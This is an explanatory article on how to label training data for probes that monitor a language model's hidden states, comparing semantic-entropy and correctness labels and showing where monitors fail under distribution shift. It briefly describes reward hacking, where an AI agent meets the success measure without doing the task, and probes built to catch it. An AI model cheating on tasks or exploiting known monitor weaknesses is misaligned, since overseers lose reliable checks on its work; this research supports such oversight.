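# Choosing the training label for internal monitors: proxy targets versus ground truth

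## Probes, labels and what a monitor is meant to detect

An internal monitor is a detector that reads a language model's internal activity as it runs and flags a particular kind of output, such as wrong answers, lies or attempts to cheat on a task. Often the detector is a probe, which is a small classifier that a developer fits to examples. Each example needs a label for the probe to predict, and the developer must decide what the label records. For a monitor of factual errors, the obvious choice is whether the model's answer was correct. Another choice is how unsure the model was, which a developer can measure without knowing the right answer.

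Developers can also monitor a model from outside, by reading its answers and written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that newer models do more of their work without writing it down, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than its predecessors did. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider such methods reliable enough to be the main line of defence, but they can already help find problems that monitoring from outside may miss.

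Some tools for reading internal activity need no labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second model to rebuild the activity from the description, rewarding the pair for accurate rebuilding. A probe takes much less compute to run but is much narrower. It outputs a single number, whose meaning depends on the label used to train it.

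### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long. This vector is the hidden state at that layer and token, which many papers call an activation. It depends on the text up to that point, so the hidden state at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question.

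Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, fitted probes at the last token of the question and at the last token of the answer. The question probe can give a warning before the model writes anything, while the answer probe can also use information from the answer.

The usual probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state. Write h for the hidden state, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a single number. The probe computes

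p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · h is the sum of each entry of h times its weight, and σ converts that sum plus b into a probability. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5 and b = −0.1. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73. If the label is "the answer is wrong", the probe estimates a 73% chance of an error.

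Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is high on training examples with label 1 and low on those with label 0. The standard measure of misfit is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gives to the example's training label. Any feature of the hidden states that separates the two groups of training examples will reduce the misfit, whether or not it represents truth or uncertainty.

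More elaborate classifiers seem to improve little on linear probes. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that small neural networks had limited gains over linear probes where the input was already informative, and generally did worse on unfamiliar data. They also found that a linear probe reached a useful level of performance with roughly 128 to 256 labelled examples. Because so few examples are needed, a developer can try several labels.

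### Target, training label and scoring label

The target is what the developer wants the monitor to flag. The training label is the quantity the probe learns to predict. The scoring label is the quantity an evaluator later compares with the probe's output. These three frequently differ in published experiments, though people tend to speak as if they were the same.

Kossen and colleagues wanted to detect hallucinations, meaning plausible but false and arbitrary answers. They trained their probes to predict whether the model's uncertainty was high or low, then scored them on whether they picked out incorrect answers. In a separate test, they scored the same kind of probe on how well it predicted uncertainty itself. A high score on that test shows that the model's uncertainty can be predicted from its hidden states, but it doesn't measure how many errors a monitor would catch.

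The scoring label can also differ from the target. When a paper reports that a probe detects wrong answers, the probe detects answers that a grader (a rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct) marked as wrong. Srey and colleagues used language models as graders, found high but imperfect agreement with people, and tell readers to treat the scores as agreement with the chosen annotation. In one of their tests, the training and scoring labels were both called correctness but came from different graders. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite labelled the short answers they used to train the probes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini labelled the claims in longer texts they used to score the probes. They chose GPT-5.4-Mini for the claims because it agreed better with people on them.

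The training examples can also differ from the cases the monitor will meet. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, wanted to detect cheating by AI agents on long, realistic tasks. It first located an internal signal of cheating in simple, artificial code examples, by taking the difference between average hidden states. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data, but no label guarantees this, so it has to be tested on the realistic cases.

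### The candidate labels

Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model answers "It's Canberra". The developer then samples ten more answers to the same question. Seven of them amount to Canberra, two to Sydney and one to Melbourne. Three internal labels come from the model's own behaviour, without outside facts:

- Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Here it is about 0.80, by the calculation below.
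- Agreement among samples is the share of samples that match the model's answer in meaning, here 7 out of 10.
- Self-judgement is the model's own verdict when someone shows it the answer and asks whether it is correct. The model might put a probability of 0.85 on "true".

Two external labels bring in the facts:

- A match with a reference answer compares the model's words with the answer stored in a dataset. The reference is "Canberra", and the model's answer contains it.
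- A grader's verdict comes from a person or a second language model that reads the answer beside the reference and decides whether they agree. Here the verdict is "correct".

The line between internal and external is less clear than the list suggests. One version of self-judgement, p(True), which Kossen and colleagues used for comparison, starts its prompt with several worked examples, each scored for whether the answer was right, so the prompt contains some outside facts.

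Matching by words has a different weakness, because it can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. A common rule, the F1 score, takes the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then divides twice their product by their sum. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the answer has five words after the rule drops the article, and only one is in the reference. The shares are 0.2 and 1, so this correct answer scores 0.33. If the reference is "George W. Bush" and the model answers "George H. W. Bush", the shares are 0.75 and 1, so the answer scores 0.86 even though it names the wrong president. Kossen and colleagues kept F1 for very short answers and had GPT-4 compare full sentences with the reference.

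To test how much this matters, Srey and colleagues trained probes on three question-answering datasets, using labels from word overlap, from AlignScore (an automatic scorer of factual consistency) and from a language model acting as judge. The judge's labels consistently gave the best probes. Part of that advantage may be circular, because the same judge was their default source of ground truth. A probe trained on a judge's labels should score well when tested against labels from the same judge. Still, the George Bush example suggests why labels based on meaning would be less noisy.

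### Computing semantic entropy

The calculation starts from a set of sampled answers, ten in the work of Kossen and colleagues, drawn with enough randomness that the model can vary its reply. A second model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" share a group. Each group gets a probability equal to its share of the samples, and the semantic entropy is

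H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), with one term for each group.

For groups of 7, 2 and 1 answers, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so the entropy H is about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten identical answers form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

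Grouping sentences by meaning makes the number useful. If every distinct sentence counted as its own group, ten differently worded sentences would also reach 2.30 even though they all name Canberra.

The formula does not account for which group is right. Seven answers of Sydney, two of Canberra and one of Melbourne would also give 0.80, and ten answers of Sydney would give 0. Semantic entropy is therefore a proxy for error only to the extent that the model tends to give inconsistent answers when it is wrong.

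To turn entropy into a yes-or-no training label, Kossen and colleagues split their questions at a threshold. They chose the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance between each value and the average on its side. With entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the cut falls between 0.3 and 1.6. A probe trained on these labels is called a semantic entropy probe. Using semantic entropy directly takes five to ten times as much computation as a plain answer because it requires sampling, but with a probe the developer samples only to build the training set. The trained probe then needs one hidden state from one answer. The training questions don't need reference answers.

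### Scoring a probe

AUROC, one of two numbers that recur in the experiments, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if wrong answers are the positive cases, a probe might score two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

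AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration error (ECE) measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins (Srey and colleagues use ten of equal width), takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose a probe gives 60 answers a 0.9 chance of being wrong, and 45 of them are wrong, a frequency of 0.75. It gives another 40 answers a 0.2 chance, and 8 are wrong, a frequency of 0.2. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. If the probe halved all its probabilities, the order of the answers and the AUROC would stay the same, but the calibration error would rise to 0.22. That is acceptable if the monitor only has to send the most suspicious answers to a reviewer, but not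 if its probabilities feed into a decision.

### Distribution shift and the puzzle

Both numbers measure a probe's performance on a particular dataset. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it runs on, such as when a probe trained on trivia questions is used on medical ones. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of only 0.63 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with the language model unchanged. A variant that describes hidden states relative to a set of anchor examples reached 0.75 in the same test, so at least part of the weakness was due to the probe. Srey and colleagues also found a clear drop on new datasets, which was larger when the type of task changed too.

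A deployed monitor can hardly avoid such shifts. Users' inputs differ from benchmark prompts, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies long inputs and conversations of many turns as settings in which probes struggle. The model can change as well. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies monitors that stay frozen while developers update the underlying model. The damage from these updates looks repairable. In a targeted grid of 216 cases, realigning the hidden states without any new labels restored all the stale monitors that were candidates for repair. Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle because nobody has yet marked the answers as right or wrong, so the developer has no direct way to tell whether the probe's scores still track correctness as they did in testing.

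Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes detected errors on unseen tasks better than correctness probes did. On familiar data, a correctness probe should do at least as well as a probe fitted to something else, given plenty of clean examples from the same source, because it is fitted to predict correctness on those examples. This argument doesn't apply under distribution shift, since the best weights for the old data may not be the best for the new. It is still puzzling that the semantic entropy probe did better, because it works on new questions only if two relations hold: the hidden states must still reveal the model's uncertainty in the same way, and that uncertainty must still go with error. A correctness probe needs only the relation between hidden states and correctness to hold.

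## The 2024 experiment with semantic entropy probes

Researchers used semantic entropy to find errors before anyone trained a probe on it. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and treated high entropy as a warning of confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model might name the correct target of the drug sotorasib on one run and a closely related wrong one on the next, when only the random seed has changed.

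One baseline was a correctness probe, a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for the probe. The probe did even worse when it was trained on a different question set from the one used to test it. Semantic entropy has no training step, so it doesn't rely on a relation learned from one question set that may not hold in another.

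Kossen and colleagues, from the same Oxford group, tried to get some of this robustness from a single answer. They presented their method, semantic entropy probes, at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference.

### Building the two probes

For each training question, they went through five steps:

1. They had the model answer once by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every position, and stored the hidden states.
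2. They sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, a setting at which the model's own probabilities decide how often each token comes up. They excluded very unlikely tokens.
3. They grouped the ten answers by meaning, comparing each with one answer from every existing group. DeBERTa-Large, a small model that judges whether one sentence implies another, compared the short answers, and GPT-3.5 compared the long ones.
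4. They computed the semantic entropy and labelled the question high or low at the threshold described earlier. Cutting the questions into two equal halves instead worked almost as well.
5. They fitted a logistic regression to predict this label from the hidden state of the greedy answer.

For the correctness probe, a grader replaced steps 2 to 4. The grader was the F1 word-overlap score for short answers, GPT-4 for Llama-2-70B's long answers, and the cheaper GPT-4o for Llama-3-70B's long answers. Each probe had 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones.

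The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences) and NQ Open (real Google searches). The team left out the accompanying passages, so the models had to answer from memory. For short answers, the team included five worked examples in the prompt and asked for the briefest possible reply. They tested this version on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini, and replies averaged about 15 characters. For long answers, they asked Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B for one complete sentence, and replies averaged about 100 characters.

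In their main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of the answer before the end marker. For the averages below, they also joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers into one input. For Llama-2-7B this gives 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, so the probe has about ten times as many weights as training examples. A linear probe with that many weights can generally fit any training labels, including mistaken ones, so a good fit to the training examples is weak evidence that the probe has learned anything general.

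### Results on familiar and unseen questions

The team first tested whether probes could predict semantic entropy from hidden states. For short answers, the probes predicted the high or low label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 in the later layers. Scores were only slightly lower at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. For long answers, the probes more often worked best in the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly carry information about the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer.

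They then tested how well both kinds of probe detected wrong answers, and on familiar data the two did about equally well. Across the six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of the correctness probe to 2.8 points in favour of the entropy probe (AUROC multiplied by 100). Some of these averages are very uncertain, and one has a standard error of 7.5 points.

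On question sets that the probes had not trained on, the entropy probe was ahead in all six cases:

| Model | Answers | Layers used for entropy probe | Layers used for correctness probe | Entropy probe's lead, AUROC points (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | short | 28–32 | 12–16 | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | short | 21–25 | 25–29 | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 76–80 | 75–79 | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
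| Llama-2-7B | short | 28–32 | 18–22 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | long | 76–80 | 31–35 | 6.2 ± 1.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | long | 74–78 | 76–80 | 2.2 ± 0.4 |

Each average covers only four question sets, so the sizes are approximate. The six rows also share those question sets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent experiments would be.

The two probes often used different layers because the team chose, for each probe, the five layers that did best on familiar data. Those layers might not be the best ones for new questions, which could have handicapped the correctness probe. But this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the entropy probe's lead. On Llama-2-70B's short answers, the two probes used almost the same layers and the entropy probe still led by 7.9 points. The entropy probe also did better across a range of layers in a layer-by-layer comparison on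 Llama-2-7B.

On unseen questions, both probes did worse than methods that sample ten answers at the time of use, including semantic entropy itself, p(True), and a simpler entropy that ignores meaning. The performance gap between semantic entropy and its probe roughly shows how much the probe loses by estimating uncertainty from a hidden state instead of from sampled answers.

### Adding a passage that contains the answer

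A probe might predict entropy from an incidental feature of the question, such as its topic. To test this, Kossen and colleagues changed the model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same. TriviaQA comes with passages that make the answers easy to find. The researchers put the passage before each question, ran Llama-2-7B again and applied a probe trained without such passages.

Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Ten answers that split into groups of 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of about 1.83, and ten that split into groups of 8 and 2 have an entropy of 0.50. Most of the probe's estimates of the probability of high entropy were near 0.9 without the passage, and they shifted clearly downwards with it.

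This is good evidence that the probe doesn't detect only the topic, because the topic did not change. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects uncertainty, since adding the passage also makes the prompt much longer and changes the hidden states in other ways. A passage of similar length without the answer would be a useful control. The test covered only the entropy probe, and a correctness probe might have responded the same way, so the result doesn't show that entropy is the better label.

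Llama-2-7B's 26% accuracy on TriviaQA without the passage is hard to reconcile with the 64.8% that the paper reports elsewhere for the same model and question set with short answers. Kossen and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the prompt in this test was unusually hard for the model, the starting entropy would be unusually high and the drop would be larger than in the main experiment. The direction of the effect would probably be the same.

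### Two explanations and what they predict

Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may be easier to read from hidden states than correctness. A model's uncertainty depends only on the model, while a correctness label also depends on the facts and on a grader that can make mistakes. As evidence, they scored each probe against its own label on data similar to its training data. The entropy probes had a significantly higher AUROC for entropy than the correctness probes had for correctness.

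That comparison is slightly unfair because grading mistakes affect the correctness probe twice. They make its training labels less accurate, and they lower its score when the grader marks some of its good predictions as bad. Even a probe that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would score below 1 if the grader made mistakes.

The argument that entropy is easier to read on familiar data doesn't explain why the entropy probe's lead appears mainly on unfamiliar data. Explaining that lead also requires the hidden states to represent uncertainty in much the same way across tasks. If they do, an entropy probe should still predict entropy well on unseen question sets, which a researcher can check separately from its ability to find errors. If noisy labels contribute to the correctness probe's disadvantage, a better grader should reduce it.

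Their other explanation is that a correctness probe learns features that correlate with right answers only in its training set. Suppose a model gets 80% of the geography questions in a trivia set right and 30% of the film questions. A probe can predict correctness fairly well on that set by recognising the topic, but this doesn't help with medical questions. The explanation fits the finding that correctness probes perform about as well as semantic entropy probes on familiar data but worse elsewhere. If it is right, the gap should shrink when the training data mix many kinds of question, because topic is then a less reliable guide. Much of the gap should also remain even with a perfect grader, since topic does correlate with correctness in the training set.

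But the same problem can affect entropy labels. If the model gets film questions wrong because it is guessing, its answers to them will vary, and the topic will predict entropy too. The entropy probe avoids this problem only if the hidden states also contain a more general signal that predicts entropy better than the topic does. Kossen and colleagues think such a signal probably exists, and give the example of uncertainty that arises when the model fails to gather the relevant facts. The explanation based on dataset-specific features therefore depends partly on the one based on readability, because a probe is less likely to rely on the topic when the hidden states contain a strong, general signal for its label.

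### Yes-no questions in BioASQ

On BioASQ, entropy probes picked up a feature of the questions. They predicted Llama-2-7B's entropy with a very high AUROC, even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues concluded that yes-no questions were the likely cause. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many of them.

A yes-no question has few possible answers, which limits the entropy. If a model answers at random and its ten samples split evenly between yes and no, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, compared with 2.30 for ten samples with different meanings. The question is then likely to be labelled "low" even though the answers are random. A probe can score well on such labels by detecting the form of the question.

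A question's form could also help a probe detect errors, because guessing works better on yes-no questions. Suppose a model answers 30 yes-no questions and 70 open ones, and gets 21 of each right. A detector that gives every open question an error score of 1 and every yes-no question a score of 0 would have an AUROC of about 0.67 (counting ties as half), even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either group.

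This matters because the entropy probe's lead on unseen data was especially large on BioASQ for Llama-2-7B. The probes in that test were not trained on BioASQ, so they can't have learned the shortcut there. But a probe that responds to how many answers are plausible would still give yes-no questions low scores.

However, BioASQ alone can't account for the whole lead. The standard errors in the table appear to describe the spread over the four question sets. If they do, leaving out any one set can lower the average by at most about one standard error, so the short-answer leads would still be roughly 5 to 7 points or more without BioASQ. Re-scoring the probes on BioASQ's open questions alone would give a more direct answer.

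### One training set or three

The paper describes the test on unseen questions in two opposite ways. According to the main text, each probe trains on one question set and is tested on the others. According to the caption of the layer-by-layer comparison for Llama-2-7B, the probes train on all the sets except the one used for testing. An appendix confirms that, for the averages in the table above, each probe was trained on a single set. The layer-by-layer comparison may have used the other arrangement, or its caption may be a mistake.

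The number of training sets affects which explanations are plausible. A probe trained on a single set can rely on a feature that predicts correctness only in that set. Such a feature is less useful when the probe is trained on three sets, so the probe should rely on it less. If the caption is right, the entropy probe's lead on Llama-2-7B persists when the sets are mixed, which would count somewhat against the idea that dataset-specific features cause the lead. If the caption is wrong, these results don't show what mixing does.

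Training on a single question set is also a rather pessimistic test of correctness labels, because a developer who has several graded sets would normally train on all of them together.

In another respect, the experiment understates the advantage of entropy labels. The team gave both probes the same number of examples, which makes the labels easy to compare. But entropy labels need no reference answers, so a developer could produce many more of them, or produce them from users' own questions. In that second case, the entropy probe would already have trained on the task that was unseen in the experiment. Kossen and colleagues propose training on unlabelled text as future work, mainly to get much larger training sets.

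### Noise in the correctness labels

The entropy probe beat the correctness probe by 7.7 to 10.5 points when answers were graded by F1 score, and by 2.2 and 6.2 points when they were graded by GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Only Llama-2-70B was tested both ways, and the entropy probe's lead on that model fell from 7.9 points on short answers graded by F1 to 2.2 points on long answers graded by GPT. This would be expected if bad grades had made the correctness probe less accurate.

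Much else also changed between the two versions. The long-answer version used half as many training examples, no worked examples in the prompt, and a different model to judge which answers meant the same. For Llama-2-70B's long answers, the team also removed training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, but only for the entropy probe. This filtering mildly improved that probe and did not help the correctness probe, so it should have widened the lead. The team did not filter Llama-3-70B's data, and the entropy probe still led by 6.2 points with GPT-4o as grader, so grading with a language model instead of word overlap does not eliminate the lead.

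*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how closely grading by word overlap matches human judgment. Three people judged each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to NQ-Open questions. The paper compared their verdicts with those of a language model and of ROUGE-L, a relative of F1 based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the human verdicts was 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for the language model. The 200 answers deliberately included many on which ROUGE-L and the language model disagreed, so ROUGE-L would score higher on a random sample.

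Kossen and colleagues probably had less noise than this in their short answers. Their five worked examples encouraged replies in the same format as the references, and *The Illusion of Progress* reports that such examples generally bring the two graders' results closer together. With worked examples in the prompt, switching the scoring from ROUGE-L to the language model raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.742 to 0.773 on Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it from 0.750 to 0.732 on Mistral-7B. These changes of 2 or 3 points are small compared with a lead of 7.7 to 10.5 points.

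Those figures concern only the scoring label, and noise in the training label may do more damage. For instance, because wordy correct answers get low F1 scores, a correctness probe could learn to flag wordiness. Such labeling errors may partly explain why Srey and colleagues got better probes from a language model's verdicts than from word overlap.

Entropy labels also contain mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the procedure put them in separate groups and treated the model as unsure, although the answers were consistent. The comparison therefore depends on which label has more noise and whether its mistakes follow a pattern that a probe can learn.

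The cleanest way to measure the effect of grading would be to regrade Llama-2-70B's existing short answers with a language model and retrain only the correctness probe. Noisy grades would be the main cause of the 7.9-point lead if most of it disappeared, but if most of it remained, that would support the idea that correctness probes learn dataset-specific features. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) presents a later benchmark that varies the grader used in training, as part of tests over five settings of increasing difficulty.

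## Later tests on unfamiliar data

The advantage that Kossen and colleagues reported in 2024 came from comparing entropy probes with correctness probes, so it concerns the choice of label. Most later experiments instead compared correctness probes with signals that need no training, such as the probability a model assigned to its own answer. If the untrained signal does better on new data, the correctness probe has generalized poorly. This doesn't show that a probe trained on an internal label would have generalized better, because that probe also depends on its training data.

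### The ProbeDrift benchmark

The broadest of the later experiments uses ProbeDrift, a benchmark that Stacey and colleagues present in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes, all on correctness labels, mostly for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of the test sets have answers averaging about two words: SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA (questions in a conversation). The other three have answers averaging about 37 words: XSum and CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) and PubMedQA (biomedical research questions).

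Each probe had 1,800 training examples. For a probe tested on TriviaQA, these came from five sources, which Stacey and colleagues order from most to least familiar:

1. TriviaQA itself.
2. Nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each, covering both question answering and summarisation ("leave one out").
3. One other question-answering dataset, MedQUAD, which is about medicine.
4. Three summarisation datasets, with 600 examples from each.
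5. One summarisation dataset, SamSum, which consists of dialogues.

They scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the remaining answers improve as an evaluator discards the most suspicious ones. Suppose a probe ranks four answers, most suspicious first, as wrong, right, wrong, right. Before the evaluator discards anything, half the answers are right. After one, two and three discards, the share of right answers is 0.667, 0.5 and 1, so the average over the four stages is 0.667. A perfect ranking would give 0.5, 0.667, 1 and 1, which averages 0.792. Discarding at random keeps the expected average at 0.5. The formula is

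PRR = (probe's average − random average) / (perfect average − random average),

which here is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75. A PRR of 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking, so PRR values look lower than AUROC values for the same detector. PRR also works when the grader gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Stacey and colleagues mainly used AlignScore, which gives scores of that kind.

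### Short answers

The most robust of the plain probes was a small neural network that reads hidden states from the model's middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The untrained rival was sequence probability, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.68. Because nobody trains this signal, its score is the same in all five settings. The PRRs for short answers were:

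| Training data | Llama: probe | Llama: sequence probability | Gemma: probe | Gemma: sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

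The probe was slightly ahead on Llama when trained on the same dataset, and behind everywhere else. Only one of the benchmark's trained methods beat sequence probability in any unfamiliar setting. That method, which uses sequence probability as one of its inputs, scored 0.59 on Llama after training on nine other datasets.

Stacey and colleagues also scored semantic entropy itself on the same short answers. It reached 0.51 on Llama and 0.53 on Gemma. These scores are below those of sequence probability but above those of the plain probe in every unfamiliar setting, which agrees with the 2024 results. But the benchmark has no semantic entropy probe, and such a probe could lose much more accuracy moving from summaries to trivia than moving between two sets of questions.

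The scores don't fall steadily from the first setting to the last. Training on a single question-answering dataset gave worse results than training on three summarisation datasets, even though the test was also question answering. Variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity of task. If so, the single training sets of the 2024 experiment may have limited how well its correctness probes performed. But MedQUAD differs from the test questions in subject as well as source, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings combine several kinds of difference between training and test data.

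Most of these figures come from one random seed per probe. On a subset of three datasets, averaging five seeds lowered the Llama probe's score from 0.36 to 0.31 after training on mixed datasets and from 0.30 to 0.22 after training on another task. The score on familiar data hardly changed, so the probe may be slightly weaker on new data than the table suggests. Training on four times as many examples with the same kind of label raised the scores only a little, from 0.36 to 0.40 and from 0.30 to 0.32.

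### Choices that familiar data hides

Besides the label, the layer and tokens a probe read affected how well it carried over to unfamiliar data. Reading the last layer instead of the middle one lowered the Llama probe's score on familiar short answers from 0.63 to 0.54. The same change lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.14 when the training data came from several datasets of another task. A probe on the last answer token scored almost the same on familiar data as one on the average of all answer tokens (0.57 against 0.58, averaged over both models), but 0.09 against 0.25 after training on another task.

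In the 2024 experiment, the correctness probe for Mistral-7B used layers 12 to 16 of 32, close to the position that proved robust in ProbeDrift, but it still scored 10.5 AUROC points below the entropy probe. A poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain that gap. Reading a single token may have hurt the correctness probe, but the entropy probe also read only one.

The fitting procedure also affects performance on unfamiliar data. In ProbeDrift, a linear probe trained on another task had a PRR of 0.26 when fitted step by step with gradient descent, but only 0.05 when fitted by solving exactly for the best weights. The exact fit probably picks up more coincidences in the training data.

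### Long answers and the choice of grader

On long answers, the best plain probe scored 0.32 on familiar data with both models. In the unfamiliar settings, its score fell to between 0.03 and 0.12 on Llama and between −0.05 and 0.10 on Gemma. Sequence probability was no help, scoring −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma, and semantic entropy scored only 0.04 and 0.06.

Sequence probability has a weakness on long text, because it multiplies token probabilities and so shrinks with length. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.08, regardless of whether the answer is sound. But length can't be the whole problem, because perplexity, which averages over tokens to remove this effect, scored only 0.03 on Llama and 0.01 on Gemma.

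Part of the problem is the grading. One author compared pairs of answers by hand and measured how well each grader's preferences matched, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (full agreement). AlignScore scored 0.84 on TriviaQA but 0.32 on the XSum summaries, and a GPT-5 judge scored 0.94 and 0.52. These figures are based on 50 pairs per dataset, but they suggest that many of the long-answer labels are wrong, both in training and in scoring.

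Stacey and colleagues then trained probes on each grader's labels and scored them with both graders. For Llama's short answers on SciQ and TriviaQA, the PRRs were:

| Grader used in training | Grader used in scoring | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
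| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

When AlignScore did the scoring, training on GPT-5's labels improved results on new data by 0.04 and 0.01, both within the variation between random seeds. The gains were larger when GPT-5 did the scoring, but a probe that had learned GPT-5's habits would also score higher by that measure. Srey and colleagues' finding that a language model's verdicts make the best training labels also holds here, though the benefit is small on an independent measure.

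Better grading did not remove the effect of distribution shift. With GPT-5 grading both the training and test data, the probe's score still fell from 0.86 to 0.55 when the training data came from another task. GPT-5 makes grading mistakes too, but they would have to be very common to explain a drop that large. This is evidence against label noise being the main reason correctness probes transfer poorly.

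For long answers, the conclusion depended on the grader. The probes trained on GPT-5's labels scored close to chance on PubMedQA when AlignScore graded the answers. When GPT-5 graded them, the same probes scored 0.69 on familiar data, 0.31 after training on nine other datasets and 0.46 after training on summaries. AlignScore gives low scores to answers that say only "yes" or "no", so a probe that tracks whether those answers are right would score poorly against it. The near-zero scores for long answers are therefore partly due to AlignScore, at least on this dataset.

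### Falling back on sequence probability

Since the probe helps on familiar inputs and sequence probability holds up on unfamiliar ones, a developer can combine them. Stacey and colleagues call their version Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far an input's hidden state lies from those in the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training data vary little. It then ranks this distance among those of the N training examples and divides the rank by N + 1, which gives a number R between 0 and 1. The weight on sequence probability is

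- R + 0.5, if R is at most 0.5
- 1, if R is above 0.5

and the probe gets the remaining weight. An input with R = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.7 on sequence probability and 0.3 on the probe. An input with R = 0.6 gets no contribution from the probe at all. Before combining the two signals, the method replaces each with its rank in the test set, because their raw values are on different scales.

This rule is cautious. If new inputs resemble the training data, their values of R should spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so the rule will ignore the probe for half of them and give it an average weight of about one eighth. Yet the combination scored 0.66 on Llama's familiar short answers, above the probe (0.63) and sequence probability (0.57). After training on nine other datasets, it scored 0.61, higher than sequence probability on Llama but not on Gemma. In the three less familiar settings, it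 scored the same as sequence probability.

The method protects a monitor when its probe stops working, as long as the fallback signal still works. On long answers under distribution shift, the method's performance fell to about zero because the fallback signal, sequence probability, was no better than chance. The method also needs a batch of answers to rank, so a monitor that scores answers one at a time would have to use a stored set of earlier scores instead.

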